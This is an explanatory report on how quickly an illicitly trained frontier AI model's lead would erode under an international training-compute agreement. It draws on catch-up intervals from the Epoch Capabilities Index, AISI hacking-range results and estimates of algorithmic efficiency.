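# How quickly a frontier AI model's strategic advantage decays

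## What it means for an illicit model's advantage to decay

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the best capability reached so far. Developers train such models by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more operations have generally produced more capable models. Because the chips are expensive and few factories can make them, several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit the computation used in a single training run. They would also send inspectors to look for chips and training runs, somewhat as nuclear inspectors look for enriched uranium.

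An agreement to limit AI training can fail if a state or company secretly trains a model above the limit and the other parties find out only after the run has ended. It is then too late for prevention, and they can only try to contain the violator by keeping it from using the model to decisive effect. How hard that is depends on how long the model stays ahead. An obstacle that delays the violator by ten months may be nearly as valuable as prevention if others would catch up within that time, but it is much less valuable if they would never catch up.

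### A limit on training, and a breach found late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has a Technical Governance Team that drafted such an agreement and published it in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example for governments to work from. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft counts training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and sets these limits:

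- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see the code and the data beforehand.
- Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

For comparison, the drafters put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

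The draft agreement also requires any cluster of chips with more computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents", worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be housed in a declared facility. Governments must register these clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of such a small cluster could hardly break the main limit.

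At the same speed per chip, a larger hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, well inside the interval between two updates of the register. The drafters say it is unclear whether anyone could find a data centre of that size. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take 10,000 chips just under four months. The drafters think intelligence services can probably locate a site that big, but the services would have to do so within those four months to catch the run in progress.

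At the end of the training run, the violator has a set of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training has adjusted and that together constitute the model. The weights are a file that the violator can copy, and no inspector can verify that the violator has deleted every copy. Running the finished model, for example to write code or plan an operation, is called inference. Inspectors could hinder training by allowing only slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods requires the chips to exchange far more data with one another than inference does. They have no similar physical means of controlling what a model does during inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that monitoring inference requires knowing about every running copy.

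The MIRI draft reflects this difference by requiring a party that discovers a forbidden run to report it and to halt it "if it is ongoing". Under that clause, a party that discovers a finished run only has to report it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well, and that their framework concentrates on training.

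### Breakout, detection and response

In arms control, breakout is a party's attempt to build something prohibited before others can stop it. Breakout time runs from the start of the attempt to its success, and it depends heavily on what the violator already has. A violator with chips and a data centre may need little more time than the training run takes. One with chips but no suitable building also needs time for construction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts this at about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt data centre. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips for their peaceful uses and accepted the shorter warning.

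Breakout time shrinks even while everyone complies. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the agreement needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. A follower that starts cheating after two years of compliance needs only 5.74 months, because the stock of computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

Detection time, a term from nuclear safeguards, is the interval between the start of a breach and its discovery. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed numerical goals in 1977 for how much material matters, how soon inspectors should detect its diversion, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The group offered the numbers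 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

Response time runs from discovery until the response takes effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds the two delays and tests whether the sum is shorter than the violator's catch-up time. The MIRI draft sets short deadlines: an accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection. But that call needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still act alone, because the draft lets any party with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The technical literature tends to leave open exactly when a government should act. *How to Catch a GPU*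 (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, explicitly excludes what triggers a response.

An agreement has already failed the test in *Agreements Have a Clock* if a breach is discovered only after training. What matters from then on is the response window, the time in which a response can still restore the other side's position. This window ends early if the violator does something irreversible with the model.

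### When an advantage is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined it as "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make.

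Both definitions are too strict for judging a breach. A violator that cannot dominate the world might still disable a rival's nuclear deterrent or do something else that nobody can undo. This report therefore uses a weaker definition, under which an advantage is decisive if it is strong enough, for long enough, to let its holder impose an outcome that others cannot reverse.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He assumes a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive lead may be hard to get, because capability may rise too smoothly for any single step to confer dominance, and military strength may still depend on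 large numbers of weapons such as drones, which better software does not produce. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

These authors disagree about how much extra capability a one-month lead provides and how fast a holder can turn capability into real-world results. Nobody has measured either quantity for a model of the relevant kind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as open questions what level of intelligence a decisive advantage would need and whether cyber attacks alone could secure one. Anyone who estimates how long an illicit model stays decisive has to make assumptions about both quantities and should state them.

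### What fades and what stays

An illicit model's advantage can decay because it depends on the model's surroundings, which can change. The model itself will be able to do next year what it can do today, and perhaps more, since Scher and colleagues point out that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better. But the same capability may give less of an advantage in a different world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient now.

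One thing that can decay is the lead, which is the gap between the violator's best model and the lawful frontier, the best capability held by those who keep the agreement. The lead shrinks when the lawful side advances faster than the violator. It is convenient to measure it in months of progress at the normal racing pace. Scher and colleagues use this kind of measure when they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

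Exclusivity means that only the violator has the capability. It ends when somebody else trains an equal model or steals the weights, or when the violator releases them. The violator can lose exclusivity and still keep its lead, because it may by then have built something better. Exclusivity also gets harder to keep over time, because the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Once many actors have a capability, one holder can no longer use it to dominate the rest, but any of them might use it to cause destruction. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) counts the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could make it effectively impossible for governments to restrain AI.

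An illicit model's advantage also depends on how vulnerable its targets are. A model that excels at hacking is most useful while computer systems still have the flaws it exploits. Scher and colleagues expect a window in which AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before other AI systems have hardened it. Defenders can shorten that window without matching the illicit model's capabilities, so this part of the advantage can fade even if the model keeps its lead. Some targets may stay vulnerable regardless, and the drafters name biological weapons as a possible case.

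### The gap formula

Of the three, the lead is the easiest to put into a formula. Let L be the lead at the moment of discovery, in months of normal racing progress. Let p be the pace of the lawful side and v the pace of the violator, each in months of racing progress per calendar month, so that a pace of 1 is ordinary racing speed and a pace of 0 is a standstill. Then:

gap after t months = L + (v − p)t

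time to parity = L / (p − v) if p is greater than v; otherwise parity never comes

Suppose the violator's lead is six months (L = 6), the lawful side resumes racing at full speed (p = 1), and sanctions and the loss of chips slow the violator to 40% of that speed (v = 0.4). The lead then shrinks by 0.6 months every calendar month and reaches zero after 6 / 0.6 = 10 months. The table keeps L at 6 and varies p and v.

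| Lawful pace p | Violator's pace v | Gap after 6 months | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 60 months |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | never |
| 0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | never |

Halving the lawful pace from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the wait by six, while doubling the lead would only double it. When the two paces are close, small errors in either pace affect the wait far more than any error in L.

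The formula is a simplification made for this estimate, not a result from the literature. It treats capability as a single quantity and assumes that both paces are constant, which would not hold if a model could speed up the development of its own successors. It also does not account for hardened targets, and it captures exclusivity only in part. In the ten-month example, the lawful side matches the original illicit model after L / p = 6 months and spends the other four catching up with what the violator has built since.

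Parity may also be the wrong endpoint. If a holder needs a gap of at least three months to impose anything irreversible, the advantage in the same example stops being decisive after five months, when the gap has fallen from six months to three. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, a much smaller gap might be enough, and the danger would then last nearly the full ten months.

The rows with p = 0 describe the situation that an agreement like MIRI's is designed to create, since it stops large training runs and restricts research into better methods. While the lawful side complies, a violator's lead does not decay, and each month the breach goes unnoticed adds v to the starting value of L.

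## Measuring how fast frontier models are overtaken

The gap formula requires a value for L, the violator's lead in months, but nobody outside the violator's laboratory can measure it directly because nobody else has the model. The best substitute is the record of public models since 2023, which shows when one developer reached a certain level and when others followed. The followers were all racing, so the intervals between these dates approximate L / p with p close to 1. They measure how long it takes to match a fixed model and don't account for the violator's further progress.

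### The procedure

1. Choose a measure on which many developers' models have scores. It can be a general index or a test of one dangerous skill.
2. Choose a level and find the date of the first model to reach it.
3. Find the first model from a second laboratory to reach that level. Its arrival ends the leader's exclusivity.
4. Find the first model from a Chinese laboratory to do so. The leading models have so far been American, so this date shows how long the capability took to reach a rival state.
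5. Find the first open-weight model (one whose weights are public) at that level. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the capability, and no government can recall it.

The analyst should also decide beforehand how close a score must be to count as a match, because that decision can move the date of the match by months.

### Dates from a general index

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) soon stops being useful, because new models come to solve nearly everything in it. The index therefore places many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that model m gets the following score on benchmark b:

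score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had no benchmarks in common. The published index rescales the capability values, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

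A single score is a crude summary of a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. If a violator trained a model mainly for one dangerous skill, a general index would understate its lead in that skill.

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Intervals are measured in months from the release of the model that set the level. A match is an equal or higher score.

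| Level set by | Score | Second laboratory | First Chinese laboratory | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 11.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 18.2 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 16.3 (Llama 3.1-405B) |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 3.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.2 (Qwen3-235B) | 7.2 (Qwen3-235B) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 3.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.0 (GLM-5.1) | 8.4 at most (Kimi K2.6) |
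| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 4.1 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 7.1 (Kimi K3) | about 7.6 (Kimi K3) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | 1.5 (Claude Fable 5) | none by 1 September | none by 1 September |

Since late 2024, a second American laboratory has usually needed between one and a half and four months to catch up with a frontier model, and a Chinese laboratory has needed seven or eight months. The last open-weight figure is approximate because Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi K3, made the model available on 16 July and said it would release the weights at the end of that month.

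Small changes in the scores would shift some of these dates. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a score 0.09 points below GPT-5.2 Pro's, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. Counting it as a match would shorten the interval in that row from 4.1 months to 1.8. GLM-5.1 exceeds GPT-5's score in the September data, at 150.85, but the May edition of the index put it just below, at 149.94.

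### First place changes hands often

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay at the top, at just over three months. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

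A violator that keeps training after its first illicit model could hold its advantage for longer than seven weeks. The September scores reproduce the count of 17 changes only if it includes the times a laboratory replaced its own model, which OpenAI did eight times. OpenAI held first place on all but 39 of the 635 days between September 2024 and 9 June 2026.

First place can also change hands by a trivial margin. Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, and their 90% intervals overlap almost completely. Four months after GPT-4's release, by contrast, it was still 6.7 points ahead of the best model from any other laboratory, Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4's year-long lead is a better precedent than the seven-week median for a breach that produced a large jump in capability.

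### Lag and catch-up time

In May 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the refits. This test is generous, and requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher would lengthen the lag to six months. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2025 had found an average lag of three months.

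These lags are shorter than the seven or eight months in the table, and only partly because of leniency. The lag method also counts from the day the leaders moved past a level, while the catch-up method counts from the day they first reached it. For example, Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score 8.4 months after OpenAI released GPT-5. But the frontier did not rise above Kimi K2.6's own score until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag method puts Kimi K2.6 only five months behind. Catch-up time is the appropriate figure for containment because a violator can start using an illicit model as soon as it exists.

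Epoch AI gives two reasons even its own estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Leading laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the frontier in the data can be lower than the real one. For example, the September scores do not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

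### Turning index points into months

Sometimes an analyst has a difference in scores and no dates, for example because investigators have obtained a copy of the illicit model and tested it. The difference converts into months of lead if the frontier's normal rate of progress is known:

L = 12 × (illicit model's score − lawful frontier's score) / (points gained per year)

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. An estimate that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year. An illicit model 8 points above the lawful frontier has a lead of 6.9 months at the first rate and 6.4 months at the second. The score adds more uncertainty than the choice of rate, because the 90% interval for a recent model's score extends about three points either way,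 or about two and a half months of progress.

We can check the conversion against Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3. The best score on the index was then 162.5, so Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind, which converts to 4.4 months. The first model to pass 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, also 4.4 months before Kimi K3's release. We should usually expect a less exact match, because the frontier advances in jumps and the trend is a straight line.

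The conversion from points to months has to use the rate at which the lawful side would actually advance. Models without the reasoning technique improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 8 points would equal 16 months of progress.

A similar conversion works for measures that grow exponentially. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with four times its rivals' task length would be two doublings, or 9.4 months, ahead. At the 8-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, the same lead would be 16 months. By May,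 the measure also had little room left to show further progress, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

### The gap on hacking tasks

If the fear is that a violator will attack power grids or military networks, specific skills matter more than general indices. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models on cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

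The low end of the range comes from a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. The high end comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. GLM-5.2 only reached the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on these, a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them, but they are closer to what a violator would want to do.

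The institute did little to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. It also warns that the result can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump.

More recent figures do not show the gap closing further. An entry dated 16 October 2026 on Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*, puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber capability. A September entry gives a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. These measures differ from AISI's, so they cannot establish that the gap has widened since July, but they suggest four months is a poor default estimate for specialised skills.

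### One attack, dated from first to last

Researchers can use AISI's range "The Last Ones" to track a single dangerous capability from its first appearance. The range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the attacker is not penalised for setting off alerts, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected organisation.

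No model had finished the range before April 2026, when AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and a week later AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. The second laboratory therefore reached this milestone only weeks after the first. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the GPT-5.5 result and observed that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

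Ten attempts are too few to rank two such models. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish two or fewer of ten attempts 38% of the time. AISI's results had changed by its May post, which put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 and a newer version of Mythos Preview at 6 of 10, so Anthropic had extended its lead without releasing a new model. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had finished.

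Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to finish, about three months after Mythos Preview. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that it succeeded once in ten attempts when tested by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI. TechInformed notes that Moonshot then released the weights, which soon made Kimi K3 the first open-weight model to finish as well. Mythos Preview's lead over Chinese and open-weight models therefore lasted about three months, if the measure is whether a model can finish at all. On average, however, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models at the time and 22 for Mythos Preview in April, so by that measure it had not yet matched Mythos Preview.

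The security company Irregular saw the same pattern on its suite of long hacking scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later reached the same threshold. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability and efficiency over long operations, and much less to basic security knowledge. For a violator planning an attack that has to work the first time, reliability may matter more than being able to finish at all. The procedure would then use a level like "finishes in at least six of ten attempts", and the clock for that level starts later and probably runs longer.

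### Why a hidden model should decay more slowly

All these dates come from public releases, and a laboratory has a model for some time before it publishes it. The interval between two releases is therefore accurate only if both laboratories waited equally long:

true interval = public interval + months the leader waited − months the follower waited

OpenAI's o3 shows how large the correction can be. Epoch AI's model table, published in May, lists o3 as first presented on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 on 9 July 2025. The lag is 2.8 months counted from o3's release, but 6.6 months counted from its presentation, if the model shown in December was already as capable as the one released. Grok 4 also waited an unknown time before its own release, and accounting for that would shorten the 6.6 months. For an illicit model, the lag starts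 when training ends, and there will never be a release to mark the date.

Keeping a model secret also deprives rivals of the help they would get from a public one. They can study what a public model does to infer which methods work, use it as a tool in their own research, or imitate it by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to large numbers of questions. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories have done this systematically through thousands of fraudulent accounts. According to The Decoder, the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and test results for Kimi K3 fit the accusation. These are allegations by parties to a commercial and political contest. But even without fraud, rivals can buy access to a model once it is public.

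Mythos Preview is evidence against giving secrecy too much weight. Anthropic never sold it to the public, yet GPT-5.5 matched it on the 32-step range within weeks. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in response in that time, so it must have been developing the model in parallel. Secrecy does not slow a rival that is already developing a similar model with similar resources. It should matter most against followers who depend on copying the leader. Once an agreement has frozen the lawful frontier, there may be no parallel programme, and the rapid exchanges of first place in 2025 and 2026 would then be a poor guide to how quickly a lead decays.

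Published figures therefore probably overstate how fast an illicit model would lose its advantage, though no study has measured by how much. A cautious estimate would assume that lawful laboratories would need at least a few months to catch up, and that they could do so that quickly only if they were close behind and could resume work at once. If they had fallen further behind, the estimate should be seven or eight months or more.

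### Could a lead of one or two years last?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives a much larger figure. It argues that if the United States and its allies act soon, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028. It puts the current American lead at several months or more. According to the paper, Chinese laboratories have stayed that close by distilling American models and by using American chips, which they get access to through smuggling and data centres abroad. If both routes were closed, it argues, China would lack the computing power to keep up, and the American advantage would grow because more chips allow more experiments and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

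Anthropic stands to benefit from this conclusion because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and the paper recommends that governments restrict its competitors' access to chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. The range of 12 to 24 months is part of a scenario, and the paper gives no calculation for it.

Suppose the lead was six months in May 2026. By the gap formula, Chinese laboratories would have to advance at 75% of the American pace for the lead to reach 12 months in two years, and at 25% for it to reach 24 months. The index shows no such slowdown up to the summer of 2026. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind the frontier when it was released in January, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July. Anthropic's forecast of a wider lead depends on policies that governments had not fully adopted, so these figures do not refute it, but they leave it supported only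 by argument.

The paper still helps estimate L because it describes what happens to followers who lose access to the leader's models. In Anthropic's scenario, they also lose their chips. A government responding to a breach could not query the illicit model, but it would normally keep its own chips and engineers. On Anthropic's reasoning, the lawful side should therefore need less than 12 to 24 months to match a comparable lead, if it is free to race.

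## Calculating when others can reproduce the model with less compute

The public catch-up times come from laboratories with many chips. Under an agreement that limits training, most followers would have much less compute (the computing operations available to a developer), because they would obey the limit or be unable to get the hardware. They could still match an illicit model eventually, because algorithmic efficiency rises. As developers improve their methods and data, they need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

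### The replication formula

Suppose the illicit model took C operations to train and a follower can use c. If the operations needed for that capability fall by a factor r each year, then after t years they have fallen to C / r^t. The follower can match the model when this equals c:

C / r^t = c

r^t = C / c

t = ln(C / c) / ln(r)

Training a model with C = 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 50,000 H100s just under four months at the speed assumed for the earlier examples. If the follower trains at the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, c = 10^24 FLOP, the original model used 500 times as much compute. At r = 3, the wait is ln(500) / ln(3) = 6.21 / 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The table gives the wait for other rates and amounts of follower compute.

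| Follower's budget (operations) | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 16 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10^25 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 10^24 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^22 | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

Investigators may know C only roughly, but this is tolerable because the calculated time depends on the logarithm of C. If they overestimate C by a factor of ten, the calculated time is too long by 2.1 years at r = 3 and by seven months at r = 60. The choice between those two rates changes the result in the 10^24 row by more than four years.

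C should be the number of operations an efficient developer would have needed at the time, which may be lower than the number the violator used. A small secret team might waste a lot of computation. If it spent 5 × 10^26 operations on a model that the best lawful methods could have produced with 10^26, a follower at the limit would need 4.2 years at r = 3, rather than 5.7.

The formula also holds the follower's compute budget constant, which is right for someone who trains at a legal limit. If the budget grows by a factor g each year, the denominator becomes ln(r) + ln(g). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing speed of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. For a follower with a fixed dollar budget and no legal limit, g would then be about 1.4, and the wait at r = 3 would fall to 4.3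 years.

The formula gives a delay of zero for a follower whose budget is as large as C, because it does not have to wait for training to require less compute. Such a follower still needs time to work out the methods, build a data centre and train the model, so the intervals between public models are a better guide to its delay.

### Catching up is different from advancing the frontier

Published estimates of r range from below 2 to 60 or more, partly because they measure different things. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that somebody has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given growth in compute.

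Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers need to know how well, for example, a vastly larger model trained with 2012 methods would have performed. Nobody trained such a model, so they extrapolate from families of smaller models.

Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the capability is possible and can copy from the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the original training compute. At r = 3, general progress would take more than three years to produce the same saving.

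Secrecy deprives followers of most of the help they would otherwise get from the leader. Until somebody else reaches the same level of capability or the model leaks, followers are in a position closer to that of a laboratory advancing the frontier. This makes catch-up rates less suitable for the replication formula than they first appear, even though the formula applies to a known level of capability.

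### How researchers arrived at 3, 6 and 60

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho, who later led the work on the Rosetta Stone index as well. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and uses data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Its starting point is an equation for a model's prediction error:

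L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that better methods count as a larger model and more text. They then calculated how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same error. With updated data, the 95% interval around their central figure of 3 is 1.5 to 64.

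Ho has since reviewed this and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He concedes that the study treated all labs as equally skilled at any given date, which is clearly false. One critic, Parker Whitfill, says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The study also stops before reasoning models, which needed roughly a tenth of the compute to get the same results on some science and math tests. Its figure of 3 is best read as a historical rate for one stage of training.

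Similar rates reported elsewhere are weak evidence of how quickly the compute needed for training falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three claims that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. One comes from this same line of work, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is inferred from the falling price of running models.

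The figure of 6 comes from Ho and colleagues in the Rosetta Stone paper. They related each model's capability score to its training compute F:

capability = k ln(F) + b

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models and assumes that models within a generation differed only in scale. When b is calculated for other models with k = 0.168, it rises by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

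This result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The estimated rates are 5 and 4 for the first two Llama generations, but 20 for Llama 3.1. More compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to methods. The intervals for the three generations range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, which makes their estimate more relevant to a hidden model, though developers often do not disclose distillation.

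Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 uses models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through their training compute over time. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data came to about 60.

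The individual lines range from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000, because some rest on only two or three models. In an example from Ho's review, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Projected over a year, that single comparison implies a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute every time they run. For example, in one of Scher's own checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat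 a model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of its training compute, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers.

Scher's overall estimate is a rate of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and he predicted that a year later somebody would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, a rate of nearly 13. They disagreed much more about method than about the number. Anyone with compute estimates for the models released by 29 September 2026 can now check both forecasts.

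Ho and colleagues had tried a method much like Scher's in an appendix. They estimated that the compute needed falls by a median factor of 10 per year, with a range from 2 to 400, but judged the method unreliable for lack of data. Scher replied that their preferred method used even fewer models. In his later review, Ho's best guess is also 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, a follower at the MIRI limit would have to wait 2.7 years, with an interval from 1.6 to 9 years.

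### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with newer and older methods. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

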